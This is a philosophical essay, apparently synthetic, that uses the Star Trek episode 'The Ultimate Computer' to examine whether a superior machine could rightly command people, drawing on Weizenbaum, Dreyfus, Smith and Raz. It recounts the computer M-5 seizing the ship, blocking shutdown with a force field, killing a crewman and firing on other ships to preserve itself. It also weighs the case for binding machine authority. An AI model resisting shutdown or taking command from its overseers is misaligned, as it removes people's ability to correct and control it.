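# Whether a superior machine could command people: Spock's remark and the traits said to be only human

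## The episode, Spock's words and the question they raise

"The Ultimate Computer", an episode of the American science-fiction series *Star Trek*, first aired on 8 March 1968. A new computer takes over the starship *Enterprise* from its captain, James Kirk, and handles its first battle exercise faster than any human crew could have. Kirk's first officer, Spock, comes from a people who live by logic. He is far more interested in the machine than Kirk is, but he tells Kirk that he does not want to serve under a computer.

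That remark raises the question of what could justify refusing to take orders from a machine that decides better than the best captain available. Most people think that whoever decides best has at least some claim to be in charge. Perhaps nothing could justify the refusal, and it comes from pride or habit. Perhaps good command takes something that no machine has. Or perhaps skill at deciding is not enough to give any person or machine the right to command others.

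### What M-5 does

Starfleet, the service Kirk belongs to, orders him to send away all but about twenty of his crew and let a computer called M-5 run the ship during tests. M-5's designer, Richard Daystrom, also designed the computers that the *Enterprise* carries. When the ship's doctor, Leonard McCoy, reminds Kirk of this, Kirk answers, "Under human control." The crew has always relied on computers to run the ship, but M-5 also decides what the ship will do.

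M-5 starts well. At a planet due for a survey, Kirk and M-5 each draw up a landing party. M-5 picks a different geologist based on the man's personnel file, and leaves out Kirk and McCoy as "non-essential personnel". Myers and Atkinson (2010), in *Star Trek Re-Watch*, comment "Fair enough", and it is hard to disagree, since a geological survey doesn't obviously need the captain. Then two other starships, the *Lexington* and the *Excalibur*, stage a surprise mock attack. M-5 stays ahead of the bridge crew throughout, and the attackers withdraw. Their leader, Commodore Wesley, sends his compliments to M-5 and his regards to "Captain Dunsel". "Dunsel" is Starfleet Academy slang for a part that serves no useful purpose.

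M-5 has already cut power to some decks and is drawing more and more for itself, and Daystrom has had an explanation each time. Then it turns the ship towards an unmanned ore freighter that poses no threat and destroys it. Kirk tries to take back control and cannot. A force field throws him across the room when he approaches the machine, and a crewman who tries to unplug it dies when M-5 connects itself directly to the engines. When Wesley returns with four ships for the main exercise, M-5 fires on them at full power and kills everyone aboard the *Excalibur*. Wesley cannot reach the *Enterprise* by radio, assumes Kirk is responsible for the attack, and gets permission to destroy the ship.

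Daystrom tries to talk M-5 out of it and breaks down. Kirk tries next, and M-5 tells him that it must survive so that people will no longer have to risk death in space. Kirk asks whether it must survive by murder, and M-5 replies that it cannot murder, because murder is contrary to "the laws of man and God". Kirk points to the dead on the *Excalibur* and asks what the penalty is. M-5 answers that it is death, and shuts itself down. Kirk then leaves the ship's shields down, gambling that Wesley will hold his fire, and Wesley does.

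### What Spock says, and when

Spock makes his remark right after the mock attack and before the freighter incident, when nearly all the evidence favors M-5. He has just reported that "the ship reacted more rapidly than human control could have maneuvered her" and praised the machine's tactics. Kirk, trying to be gracious, concedes that such a computer might be practical. *Real Life in Star Trek, The Ultimate Computer* (2021) gives the fullest wording of Spock's reply: "Practical, Captain? Perhaps. But not desirable. Computers make excellent and efficient servants ..." He adds that "the starship also runs on loyalty to one man" and that nothing can replace "it, or him".

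Spock grants that command by computer may work, but he denies that it is desirable and says he does not want to serve under a computer himself. Summarizing his remark as "computers make excellent servants but poor commanders" turns a preference into a claim about competence, which needs quite different evidence. The claim about competence would be disproved by any machine that commanded well. Spock has just watched a machine do so, as far as he can tell, and he still does not want to serve under one.

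The remark is easily quoted without its opening words, in which Spock concedes that putting a machine in command might be practical. A file of *Star Trek* quotations from FreeBSD, a free operating system, starts at "Computers make", and so does TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*.

A real doubt about computers' competence to command appears in a later series, *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in the episode "Booby Trap", which Reactor's *Star Trek* (2011) dates to 30 October 1989. The ship is caught in a trap, and the chief engineer proposes giving the computer total control because it can adjust course faster than any human. The first officer, William Riker, says that computers have always impressed him with their ability to take orders, but "I'm not nearly as convinced of their ability to creatively give them." Inverse's *Jean-Luc Picard, Automation, and the Giant Flying Gray Area* points out that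 Riker regularly leaves Data, an android, in charge of the ship, so it is not clear how seriously he means it. Still, a computer that gave creative orders would resolve Riker's doubt, but it would not answer Spock.

One could object that the line about loyalty is a claim about competence after all, since a ship that "runs on" loyalty will run worse under a computer if its crew cannot be loyal to one. The objection has some merit, but it concerns how people respond to a commander, not how good the commander's decisions are. It also hardly applies to M-5, which Daystrom built to need no crew. It is also debatable whether a ship should run on loyalty to a single person. *Real Life in Star Trek* finds the phrase authoritarian and would have preferred shared goals. The argument from loyalty belongs with the other claims of people who live under command, and it needs more support than one line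 of dialogue.

Spock may simply be being kind, as Myers and Atkinson describe him as comforting his captain, but he holds to the same view at the end of the episode, when nobody needs comfort. McCoy invites him to debate whether compassion keeps men ahead of machines. Spock declines, and maintains only that "computers are more efficient than human beings, not better". McCoy asks which he prefers to have around, and Spock says that he has already answered that. M-5 has killed several hundred people by then, yet Spock does not say that computers make terrible captains.

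### What the others say

Kirk's objection, made to Daystrom early on, is that "there are certain things men must do to remain men." *Real Life in Star Trek* interprets this as a worry about masculinity, which the wording invites. Atkinson interprets it more broadly, as a claim that a life without work would be bad for people, and she notes that the series never portrayed idleness favorably. On either reading, the harm Kirk fears would occur even if M-5 did the job perfectly, and it might be worse then because nobody would have a reason to take the job back.

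Daystrom replies that there are other things a man like Kirk might do, and that perhaps what Kirk minds is losing a captain's prestige and ceremony. Troubled by this, Kirk later tells McCoy that he feels M-5 is dangerous but cannot say why. He wonders whether he is afraid of losing his job, or its prestige and power, and asks, "Am I that petty?" McCoy declines to answer and says that a man aware enough to ask that question can ask it of himself. *Star Trek Computing* (2015), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that the conversation sounds like many that people have today.

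Kirk's doubt matters because anyone who argues that machines should not be in charge can be suspected of simply defending their own position. The suspicion fits Kirk better than Spock, who has no captaincy to lose and who wanted M-5 to succeed, though according to *Episode Review of Star Trek* he wanted this for Daystrom's sake and not because he thought the result desirable. Suspicion about a person's motive also does not answer their objection, since Kirk could be petty and still be right.

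Daystrom's motives turn out to be worse than Kirk's. He made his great discovery at twenty-four and has spent decades trying to prove that it was no accident. But his case for M-5 is serious. He says that a starship needs a crew of 430, and that with M-5 it needs none: "Men no longer need die in space or on some alien world." If that is true, then everyone who insists on a human captain and crew is asking some of them to die for that. McCoy hears Daystrom's argument, but nobody in the episode really answers it. Myers complains that Kirk never even tells Daystrom that he likes being out there. The nearest Kirk comes is quoting a poem about the sea to McCoy over a drink.

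After Wesley spares the *Enterprise*, McCoy says, "Compassion. That's the one thing no machine ever had." He thinks it may be what keeps men ahead of machines. Unlike Spock, McCoy is making a claim about what a machine can do.

### Why the plot settles little

M-5 ends up killing people, but this does little to prove Kirk right, because the machine does not fail in the way he predicted. According to the reference article *The Ultimate Computer (episode)*, Kirk tells Daystrom that M-5 can only process the information given to it and cannot make value judgements. Daystrom later reveals that he impressed human engrams, memory patterns from a living brain, on M-5's circuits, and then that the brain was his own. Spock thinks that M-5's drive to preserve itself probably comes from these engrams, so the fault is at least partly human. CounterPunch's *Star Trek's "The Ultimate Computer" and Today's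 Fears About AI* quotes Marc Cushman, who wrote a history of the show's production, as saying that M-5 failed because it resembled a person so closely, including in its ambition and muddled morals.

*Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay that reads the episode as a deliberate humanist critique of computing, also traces M-5's behaviour to its inventor's unstable emotions, but then blames the usual failings of computers, such as a poor sense of context and an overly literal reading of instructions. The episode gives some support to both diagnoses. M-5 mistakes an exercise for a real attack, which looks like a computer's error. It also leaves a dead circuit switched on as a decoy, so that Spock and the chief engineer waste time on it, which looks more like human cunning. Anyone who uses M-5 as evidence against machines in command has to say which of these flaws killed the crew of the *Excalibur*, and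 the script gives no way to tell.

The ending also fits badly with McCoy's moral. M-5 stops because it accepts a moral argument and applies the conclusion to itself, which Daystrom fails to do. Kirk had to point out what it had done, but a machine with no grasp of right and wrong would have gone on firing. Kirk later explains his gamble on Wesley by saying that any other commander "would have simply followed orders and destroyed us". If he is right, compassion sets Wesley apart from most human captains as well as from the machine.

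Above all, the story is fiction. Laurence Wolfe, a mathematician fascinated by computers, wrote the first version, which was mostly about M-5 and Daystrom and barely featured the crew. D. C. Fontana rewrote it heavily and put Kirk's fear of replacement at the centre, as a comment on the jobs Americans were losing to machines in the 1960s. Myers observes that the audience is only waiting for M-5 to go wrong and prove the captain right. Kirk's instinct proves correct because a scriptwriter wanted it to, so it is no evidence that hunches are reliable, though Atkinson is impressed that it beat all the logical predictions. Fontana could have had M-5 let the freighter pass without making any argument in the episode stronger or weaker.

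*Computational Complexity* asks what if the computer just did its job, which is the better question. Nobody needs a philosophical reason to refuse orders from a machine that shoots at its own side. Spock was talking about the hard case, M-5 as it looked after the mock attack, when it had picked a good landing party and won a battle.

### Ability, standing and complaint

The question is difficult partly because "superior" can refer to ability, as in a superior chess player, or to rank, as in a superior officer. Starfleet moves from the first sense to the second in its experiment, as though winning the exercise were already a reason to hand over the ship. Even among people, greater ability doesn't automatically bring rank. Spock can out-calculate Kirk, but no one aboard concludes that he should be captain. Here, a superior machine is one that decides better than the best available person in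 the matter at hand, which leaves open whether it should have any rank. Command is the authority to give orders that others must follow, together with responsibility for the result.

With those two apart, the objections to M-5 come down to three questions.

1. Does the machine lack an ability that command requires?
2. Does it lack the standing to command, however able it is?
3. Do the people under it have a complaint even if it lacks neither?

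Kirk's point about value judgements and McCoy's about compassion both concern an ability that machines are said to lack, usually called judgement. It means weighing a particular case, including anything the rules don't cover, and caring about getting it right. People who say machines lack judgement contrast it with calculation, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later did at length.

The question of standing is what entitles anyone to command. One possible answer is accountability, which means having to explain a decision to others and to bear blame, penalty or the duty to repair the harm. If M-5 cannot be accountable, and neither Kirk nor Daystrom could fairly answer for the dead of the *Excalibur*, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. A related idea is legitimate authority, a right to direct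 others that gives them a duty to comply. M-5 behind its force field has power over everyone on the ship, but it would be odd to say that they owe it obedience.

The complaint of the people under command is the hardest of the three to define and the closest to what Spock and Kirk say. Spock's "no wish to serve" and Kirk's "remain men" are both about what living under such a commander would be like or would do to people, and neither depends on the commander making mistakes.

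Much of the practical argument is about machines whose role falls between servant and commander. Under human oversight, a person can check, stop or reverse a machine's decisions. Kirk has this control at the start of the tests, when two officers watch every change of course, and loses it when M-5 shuts him out. A person overrides a machine by replacing its recommendation with their own decision, as Kirk would have done if he had insisted on his own choice of geologist. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The officers would have shown it if they had stopped watching the course changes because the first dozen had been fine.

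The three questions call for different remedies, so it matters which one an objector has in mind. A better machine could supply a missing ability. New laws or institutions might provide standing without any change to the machine. The complaint of the people under command, if it is sound, could remain after both changes.

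## The case that machines calculate but cannot judge

Kirk says that M-5 cannot make value judgements, and McCoy says that no machine ever had compassion. Neither explains why a machine that keeps giving good orders would need judgement or compassion, but several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to. They argue that judging means understanding what is at stake and caring about it, so a machine can reach the right answer more often than any captain without judging anything. If command requires judgement, a machine that only calculates is unfit for it.

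### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s and was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Its main distinction, according to Just Tech's summary, is between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation, so someone could in principle program it. Choosing comes from judgement, which can include emotions and other non-numerical factors. A person with judgement can compare apples and oranges without first scoring both on one scale. A captain does something similar when she weighs her crew's exhaustion against a promise to a colony that needs medicine.

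Weizenbaum saw no way to set a limit, at least in principle, on the intelligence a computer could reach. But he expected that intelligence to remain alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer would learn about the world differently from a human being. His main concern was which tasks people ought to hand over to computers. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, *What computers shouldn’t do*, lists battlefield planning among the decisions he would have kept from them, along with law cases and psychotherapy.

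Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes Weizenbaum's sharpest statement of this point. Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Suppose a computer refuses a prisoner parole because many men from his street reoffend, and he would in fact have reoffended. A judge who reached the same correct answer on that ground would still have treated the man badly, because the judge would have considered nothing about him except his address.

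The example supports Weizenbaum, but a different program might consider the man's own conduct. To rule out every program, Weizenbaum must show that any ground a computer could use is as bad as the address. He asserts this with the words "always and necessarily" but gives no reason. He then softens the claim by saying that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because they do not "now" have any way of making computers wise. That would be a reason to wait, and it would no longer apply if someone found a way.

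Earlier in the book he does argue that a computer's decision is not judgement, because the computer applies only logic and its calculation could have only one outcome. The point about outcomes is weak. The evidence may leave a good judge only one possible verdict, and a programmer could give a computer several possible outcomes by adding a random number, but that would not make the computer wiser. His other claim, that judging takes more than logic, is better, but it needs an account of what else judging takes.

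### Dreyfus on skill that does not consist of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one version of this case, starting with *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, describes how people become good at things. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With practice, she also notices things the rule leaves out, like the sound of the engine. An expert changes gear without thinking about rules. Experts who are asked for their rules tend to recite the ones they learned as beginners, which poorly describe what they now do. So a machine programmed with those rules performs like a beginner, only much faster.

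Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply this to morality. Their subject is autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. The philosopher John Danaher sets out their first argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015): a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write moral judgement down as a complete list of principles, and nobody can do that, so no machine can exercise moral judgement.

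Those who say machines cannot judge draw on John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Military orders produce many such cases. Suppose a captain has orders to fire on any ship that crosses a certain line, and a ship with a dead engine drifts over it. Whoever wrote the orders could have added an exception for drifting ships, but then the next ship might be pretending to drift. At some point somebody has to look at the ship and see what is going on.

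### Smith on reckoning and a stake in the world

Dreyfus's argument concerns machines that follow rules. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, tried to say what machines would lack even if they didn't follow rules. He calls what machines do "reckoning". In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he applies the term to both older AI, which worked by logic on symbols, and newer AI, which learns from data. By his definitions, which Keer (2022) quotes at length in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a reckoning system handles representations that mean something to us but does not understand what they are about. A system with judgement knows that how things look can differ from how they are. When the two differ, it defers to the world, and it cares about getting this right.

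Smith's example is a computer copying a file to a USB stick. You click the button, and just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps your stick for his. The computer copies the file onto his stick. This is a mistake, and Smith's complaint is that the computer has no way of understanding that the situation has changed. It deals with "whatever is in the drive", which is now the trickster's stick. A programmer could make it check the serial number, but the trickster could copy that too. A good enough copy might also fool you, but you had a particular stick in mind, so if you found out about the swap, you would know that the file had gone to the wrong place.

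A commander who relied only on descriptions would be alarming. M-5 fires on Wesley's ships because they fit its description of attackers, without checking whether they are really attacking.

Smith believes that good thinking depends on caring, and there is a fair case for this. Any description of a situation leaves things out. A nurse who wants to complete a form will stop once she has filled in every box, but one who wants the patient to get well may notice something the form has no box for. This is a better argument for McCoy's compassion than the one he gives, because it explains why a commander without compassion might miss things.

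Smith sets a high standard for judgement, though. Keer points out that he also uses the word in its everyday sense, for wisdom, prudence and even virtue, and she finds it hard to tell where he is describing a specific mechanism and where he is only sketching. Many captains would fail his test on an ordinary day. He accepts that people should aim at this standard and often miss it. Someone who wants a human captain on these grounds therefore has to show both that machines fall short and that actual captains come close enough for the difference to matter.

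### What the view implies for command in war

Military planners often describe decisions using the "OODA loop" devised by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist: observe, orient, decide, act, and then begin again. Many people conclude that whoever completes the loop fastest wins. That belief makes automation very attractive, and so does M-5's mock battle.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks that this misreads Boyd. Boyd cared most about orientation, the step in which a commander uses his culture, training and past experience to make sense of what he sees. Orientation shapes both what he notices and what he decides. Johnson grants that machines can help with observation, for instance by watching many sensor feeds at once and flagging odd patterns, but he doubts that they can orient themselves. An enemy tries to change the rules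 of the game, so past data may mislead. There is also hardly any data on nuclear war, so a machine would have to learn about it from simulations. And some questions in war are not predictions, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, or when to make peace instead of escalating.

From this he concludes that the more armies use AI, the more they need human judgement. A machine's choice in a small engagement can quickly affect the whole war, so somebody has to ask whether a recommendation that makes sense locally still serves the purpose of the campaign. Armies already expect junior officers to make this judgement under "mission command", in which senior commanders say what they want to achieve and leave much of the method to the people on the spot. A lieutenant has to work out what the general would want in a situation the general didn't foresee.

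Johnson's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe an automated warning of an incoming missile. The system had mistaken light reflecting off clouds for a launch. Petrov's decision shows that a person can doubt a machine when the stakes are enormous. But that machine was a faulty detector, nothing like a superior machine, and we cannot infer from one good decision how often officers in his position would get it right. Johnson himself cites research finding that people under stress and time pressure tend to defer to machines.

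His other arguments also prove less than they seem to. No living general has fought a nuclear war either, so the shortage of data is a problem for everyone. His 2022 article was about "narrow" systems, built for particular tasks, and he concedes at the end that a machine with general intelligence could complete the whole loop without human help and outwit any human opponent. He worries that such a machine would probably attach little importance to the ethical side of war. So by his own account, machines might acquire orientation, but Smith's objection that the machine doesn't care would remain.

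### One order, two sets of reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument is meant to apply even to a machine that makes no bad choices. They argue that people in war should act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for moral reasons even when it does exactly what morality requires.

Suppose fire breaks out on a ship with forty people aboard, three of them in the burning compartment. Sealing the hatch will kill the three, but leaving it open long enough to reach them will probably sink the ship. The captain orders the hatch sealed. On an identical ship, a machine gives the same order at the same moment. What is missing on the second ship?

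A better machine could match any ability the captain might have to spot another way out or to check that the fire was really that bad. Suppose it gives the order a wise captain would give in every fire. Both rely on the fact that three deaths are fewer than forty. But the captain sees three people with a claim to be rescued, and decides that she cannot honour it. She will think of their deaths as a terrible loss even though she was right to give the order. The machine compares two numbers, and would do the same if they stood for crates.

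That difference seems real, and Purves and colleagues try to show that it matters by comparing machines with two kinds of soldier. Both obey all the laws of war, but one fights because he hates the enemy's race, and the other is a sociopath to whom moral reasons mean nothing. Most of us would not want an army of either, even if its soldiers never shot the wrong person.

The racist is a poor comparison because we object to his hatred of his victims, and a machine doesn't hate anyone. The sociopath is a closer comparison. Part of the unease about him is surely a suspicion that he will stop obeying the laws when it suits him. The argument has to set that part aside because it assumes a machine that behaves well, but some unease remains. If I were one of the three behind the hatch, I would want whoever condemned me to understand what they were doing, though I would care much more that they were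 right.

The crux is how much less often the machine errs. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20 percent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5 percent of the time. On these invented figures, insisting on the soldier would mean accepting four times as many wrong targets for the sake of his better reasons. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that this could be too many. They say their objection always counts against using the machine but can be outweighed, for example if the machine makes far fewer mistakes.

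Real soldiers also don't always act for good reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right ones but may not. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom were among the three original authors, later admitted in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much morally whether a person or a machine does the killing.

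The argument may be even weaker for command than for weapons. Nobody acts for a moral reason at the moment an autonomous weapon fires, but when a machine orders a hatch sealed, a sailor who knows there are people inside has to close it. She can supply the understanding that the machine lacks, as long as she is free to refuse. If she must obey whatever she thinks, her understanding doesn't affect the outcome, and the arrangement also seems rather cruel towards her.

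### Turing's reply to lists of disabilities

Alan Turing heard such claims long before Weizenbaum. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he listed things people said no machine would ever do: be kind, have initiative, tell right from wrong, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream. He observed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, much as someone who had only ever lived in one English village might conclude that everyone speaks English.

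He also noticed that when people were told how a machine might do one of these things, they found the method mechanical and decided that it didn't count. History partly supports him. In the eighteenth century people admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and Hobbes had earlier defined reason as "nothing but reckoning". Calculation lost much of its prestige once machines could do it. When people say that machines can't judge, "judgement" may just be their name for whatever machines haven't done yet.

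Turing's reply is strongest against predictions. If "cannot judge" means that machines will always mishandle the drifting ship, it is a prediction based on past machines, and such predictions have often been wrong. The reply also weakens Dreyfus's argument. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once. But it doesn't follow that people aren't machines. Their behaviour might still obey laws of nature they have never heard of, and a machine could work the same way, without a rule book.

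The reply is weaker against the claims about grounds and reasons. Weizenbaum allowed that the computer might get the right answer, and Purves and colleagues assume that it does, so neither predicts a failure that a better machine could disprove. Turing himself comes close to Weizenbaum's point about alien intelligence. He thought a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream was no great loss, but that it might make it harder for the machine and a person to be friends in the way that people are. That difficulty would matter for a captain whose crew needs to trust her.

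### Machines that learn from examples

A more direct problem with the argument from rules is that people no longer build the leading systems by writing down rules for each decision. Danaher makes this objection to the first argument of Purves and colleagues. A programmer can have a machine work out its own principles from a large number of cases, so nobody has to write moral judgement down. He adds that one might copy a human brain instead, which is roughly what Daystrom did with M-5, although M-5 turned out badly.

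I think this objection is decisive against the argument from rules. A learner driver who becomes an expert through practice, without being able to say what she has learned, sounds much like a neural network. Dreyfus came to see this, and by the 1992 edition of his book he took neural networks more seriously than rule-based programs. But he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do unless they shared human needs and had something like a human body. His argument then depended on what a learner must be like, as Smith's had from the start.

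Smith's view therefore holds up better. He had learning systems in mind when he wrote, and he thought they were still reckoning. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and friend of his, says the same of language models in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute given the year after his death. She counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation as reckoning. She says language models got the world "on a silver platter", as text by people who had already made sense of it. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. She calls this her own view, and it is hard to see how one would test it. A model trained on the writing of millions of people describing what they care about can describe caring, so its descriptions of itself are poor evidence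 either way.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that we can't avoid leaving some judgement to machines if AI companies succeed in what they are trying to build. They want machines that are both generally capable and good, and such a machine would have to make moral judgements of its own. This makes it harder to leave open the question of whether machines can judge.

Giving a machine a stake in the world, as Smith advises, would not ensure that it cared what happens to the crew, which is what they need from a commander. M-5 already has a stake in its own survival, and that makes it a more dangerous commander than an indifferent machine would have been.

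## The case that the better decider should command

Anyone who says a superior machine lacks some human trait has to say what the trait does for a commander. McCoy names compassion. If compassion improves a commander's decisions, a machine without it will decide worse, so it isn't superior and nobody needs a further argument for refusing to serve under it. If it doesn't, a machine without compassion can still decide better than any captain, and McCoy has to explain why command needs compassion.

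The first answer is a prediction about the machine's record, so people who give it must accept that it could turn out to be wrong. The philosopher James Moor thought that experience should settle whether a computer is competent to make a decision. If caring helps nurses notice more, their patients should do better than a machine's. If the machine's patients do better instead, the machine must either notice as much in some other way or make up for what it misses.

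A machine whose strengths outweigh its lack of compassion poses a problem for both sides of the debate. It might lose two battles a year because it lacks compassion, but win ten that a human captain would lose by being slow. It would then be superior even though compassion would help it. The obvious remedy is to put a compassionate officer beside it, but that only makes sense if the officer improves the results.

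A trait could also matter so rarely that a test misses it. A machine that has handled a thousand ordinary alarms well has shown little about how it would handle the one Petrov faced. That is a good reason not to put it in charge of nuclear warnings yet, but the objection would not apply to a machine that had somehow proved better than people at those rare alarms too.

The second answer is stronger than it sounds. Few people think the loser of an election should govern if he turns out to be cleverer than the winner. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the philosopher David Estlund's term for that mistake, the "expert/boss fallacy". *Automatic Authorities* (2024) sets three standards for power: it must serve the right ends, be exercised in the right way, and be held by the right people. The third standard matters more the more an institution pervades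 people's lives, and few institutions do that more than a starship. M-5's skill helps it meet the first standard and perhaps the second, but has no obvious bearing on the third.

So McCoy can say that a commander needs compassion for some purpose other than deciding well. He would then be arguing about the right to command, not ability, and would have to accept that M-5 might do the job better than Kirk. He would also have to explain where the right to command comes from. The most influential theory of legitimate authority is little help to him, because it bases that right mostly on ability.

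### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. One of the people he had to answer was the anarchist Robert Paul Wolff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Wolff held that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, so she never owes obedience to anyone. If Wolff is right, Spock shouldn't serve under either M-5 or Kirk.

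Raz argues that authority can serve the people under it by helping them act on reasons that already apply to them. On his "normal justification thesis", one person has authority over another if "the alleged subject is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting the directives as binding and trying to follow them than by working out alone what those reasons require (quoted in Placani 2021, *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*).

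Suppose a helmsman has to steer a ship through a minefield. He already has a reason to avoid the mines, and the navigator has a chart of them that he lacks, so he will avoid them better by following her directions than by watching the water himself. That gives her authority over him in this matter, whatever their ranks. A machine with a better chart than hers seems to have a stronger claim to that authority.

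The reasons have to be the helmsman's own. Under what Raz calls the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A directive can serve those reasons indirectly. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member may not care about slides, but she wants the club to run well, and the board can judge better than she can what that requires. M-5 would fail this condition if it cut power to the crew's decks merely to preserve itself. A machine that manages workers could also fail it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes an AI supervisor meant to maximise productivity while keeping employees satisfied. The employees may well have a reason to help the firm prosper, but that reason probably doesn't extend to doing work that injures their backs.

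Reasons are also different from wishes. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that for Raz, someone can in fact have a reason to do something even if they don't believe they do. A helmsman who dislikes taking orders from the navigator has just as much reason to avoid the mines. On this theory, Spock could still have a duty to obey a computer despite having "no wish to serve" under one.

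Commanding takes more than being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A storm forecast, like a diagnosis, is a reason to believe something. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), Raz requires that an authority be able to communicate its directives, and that people be able to tell what the directives are without weighing the reasons again. The paper adds that an authority must be able to issue directives. A gunner told to "fire only if it is right to fire" must still work out whether firing is right, but one told to "hold fire until six o'clock" knows what to do. M-5 could easily give orders of the second kind.

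In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz compares following an authority to relying on a technical device. He says that in both cases "one's ultimate self-reliance is preserved", because your own judgement led you to rely on it. A captain who trusts a compass still thinks for himself, and perhaps the same is true of one who trusts M-5. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, finds this too reassuring, because even if Raz's theory is correct, people give up one part of their autonomy for the sake of another. The sailor still decides whom to follow, but no longer decides what to do. Gur cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's warning that people who submit to authority lose their sense of responsibility, which is a serious loss when the order is to fire on somebody.

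Spock's other point, that a starship runs on loyalty to one man, resembles a common complaint about the theory. Critics say that legitimate authority, at least in politics, needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz allows such bonds a small role. As Kirby reports, consent or loyalty can make an authority legitimate when it only just falls short of the normal test. So a crew's devotion might justify keeping Kirk in command if he were slightly worse than M-5, but not if he regularly lost ships that M-5 would have saved.

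### Why an order replaces the officer's own weighing

Raz thinks a binding directive gives you a reason to do what it directs and also an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on the considerations against doing it. On his view, someone who gives a superior machine's orders a lot of weight, but still expects to weigh them against everything else she knows, misunderstands what orders are. Placani compares the authority to a judge, who hears both sides and gives a verdict that replaces their arguments. If the losing side could still have its arguments weighed against the verdict, there would have been little point in going to court. Similarly, if the machine has already taken the fuel supply into account in setting a course, an officer who counts fuel use against the course is counting it twice.

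Suppose a machine would get 90 of 100 decisions right. An officer follows it in 80 and overrides it in the other 20, where the machine would have been right 14 times and the officer is right 8 times. (These add up to more than 20 because some decisions have more than one good answer, as when either of two geologists might do.) The machine is right in 76 of the 80 decisions that the officer leaves alone, so the total is 76 + 8 = 84, compared with 90 if the officer had never overridden it.

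The officer had a real sense of when the machine was more likely to be wrong. It was right in 95 percent of the decisions he left alone and only 70 percent of those he overrode. But he was right in only 40 percent of the decisions he took over, perhaps because they were hard for him as well. Overriding the machine would have improved the results only if he had been right in more than 70 percent of those decisions.

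Giving the machine's orders great weight would not have saved him. He may have done so already, and overridden them only when he felt sure. Unless he tends to be right when he feels sure, he will keep making bad decisions this way, and he can't tell from the feeling alone whether he is right. This is the practical argument for treating the machine's orders as final.

The figures are invented, and they treat every decision as equally important. Suppose the 14 decisions were about landing parties, and one of the officer's 8 saved the crew of the *Excalibur*. Then 84 would be a much better result than 90. Raz's test concerns how well people comply with their reasons, and several hundred lives are a weightier reason than a geologist's qualifications. A fair comparison of a machine with an officer has to consider how serious their mistakes are as well as how many they make.

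The argument also does not require obedience in everything. Suppose the officer knows that the machine is bad at recognising ships with dead engines. He overrides it in only five such cases, in which it would have been right once and he is right four times. The total rises to 93. Raz can accept this, because the machine never met his test for ships with dead engines and so has no authority over that matter, though it keeps its authority over others. An order also excludes only some reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manager's instructions exclude an employee's view that some other task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. A helmsman under M-5 should keep quiet about a slightly quicker route, but should speak up if the ship is about to destroy a harmless freighter.

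The arithmetic also doesn't prove that exclusionary reasons exist. *Against Deference to Authority* proposes justified habits of obedience instead, which would still help people act better than they would by deliberating on their own. An officer who habitually followed the machine would get 90 decisions right, the same number as one who believed that its orders excluded his own reasons. According to the paper, such habits are likely to vary widely between individuals, which seems sensible, since a recruit should probably have a stronger habit of obedience than someone who has spent years learning where the machine goes wrong.

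### Decisions people should make for themselves

Raz's "independence condition" limits the better decider's authority to matters in which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for yourself. Hardly anyone, for example, would mind being told how to steer through a minefield. Kirby connects the condition with Raz's view that people partly create their own moral world, making things valuable for themselves by taking on projects and relationships. Even if a machine correctly predicted whom you would be happy with, it would matter that a marriage it ordered you into was not your own choice.

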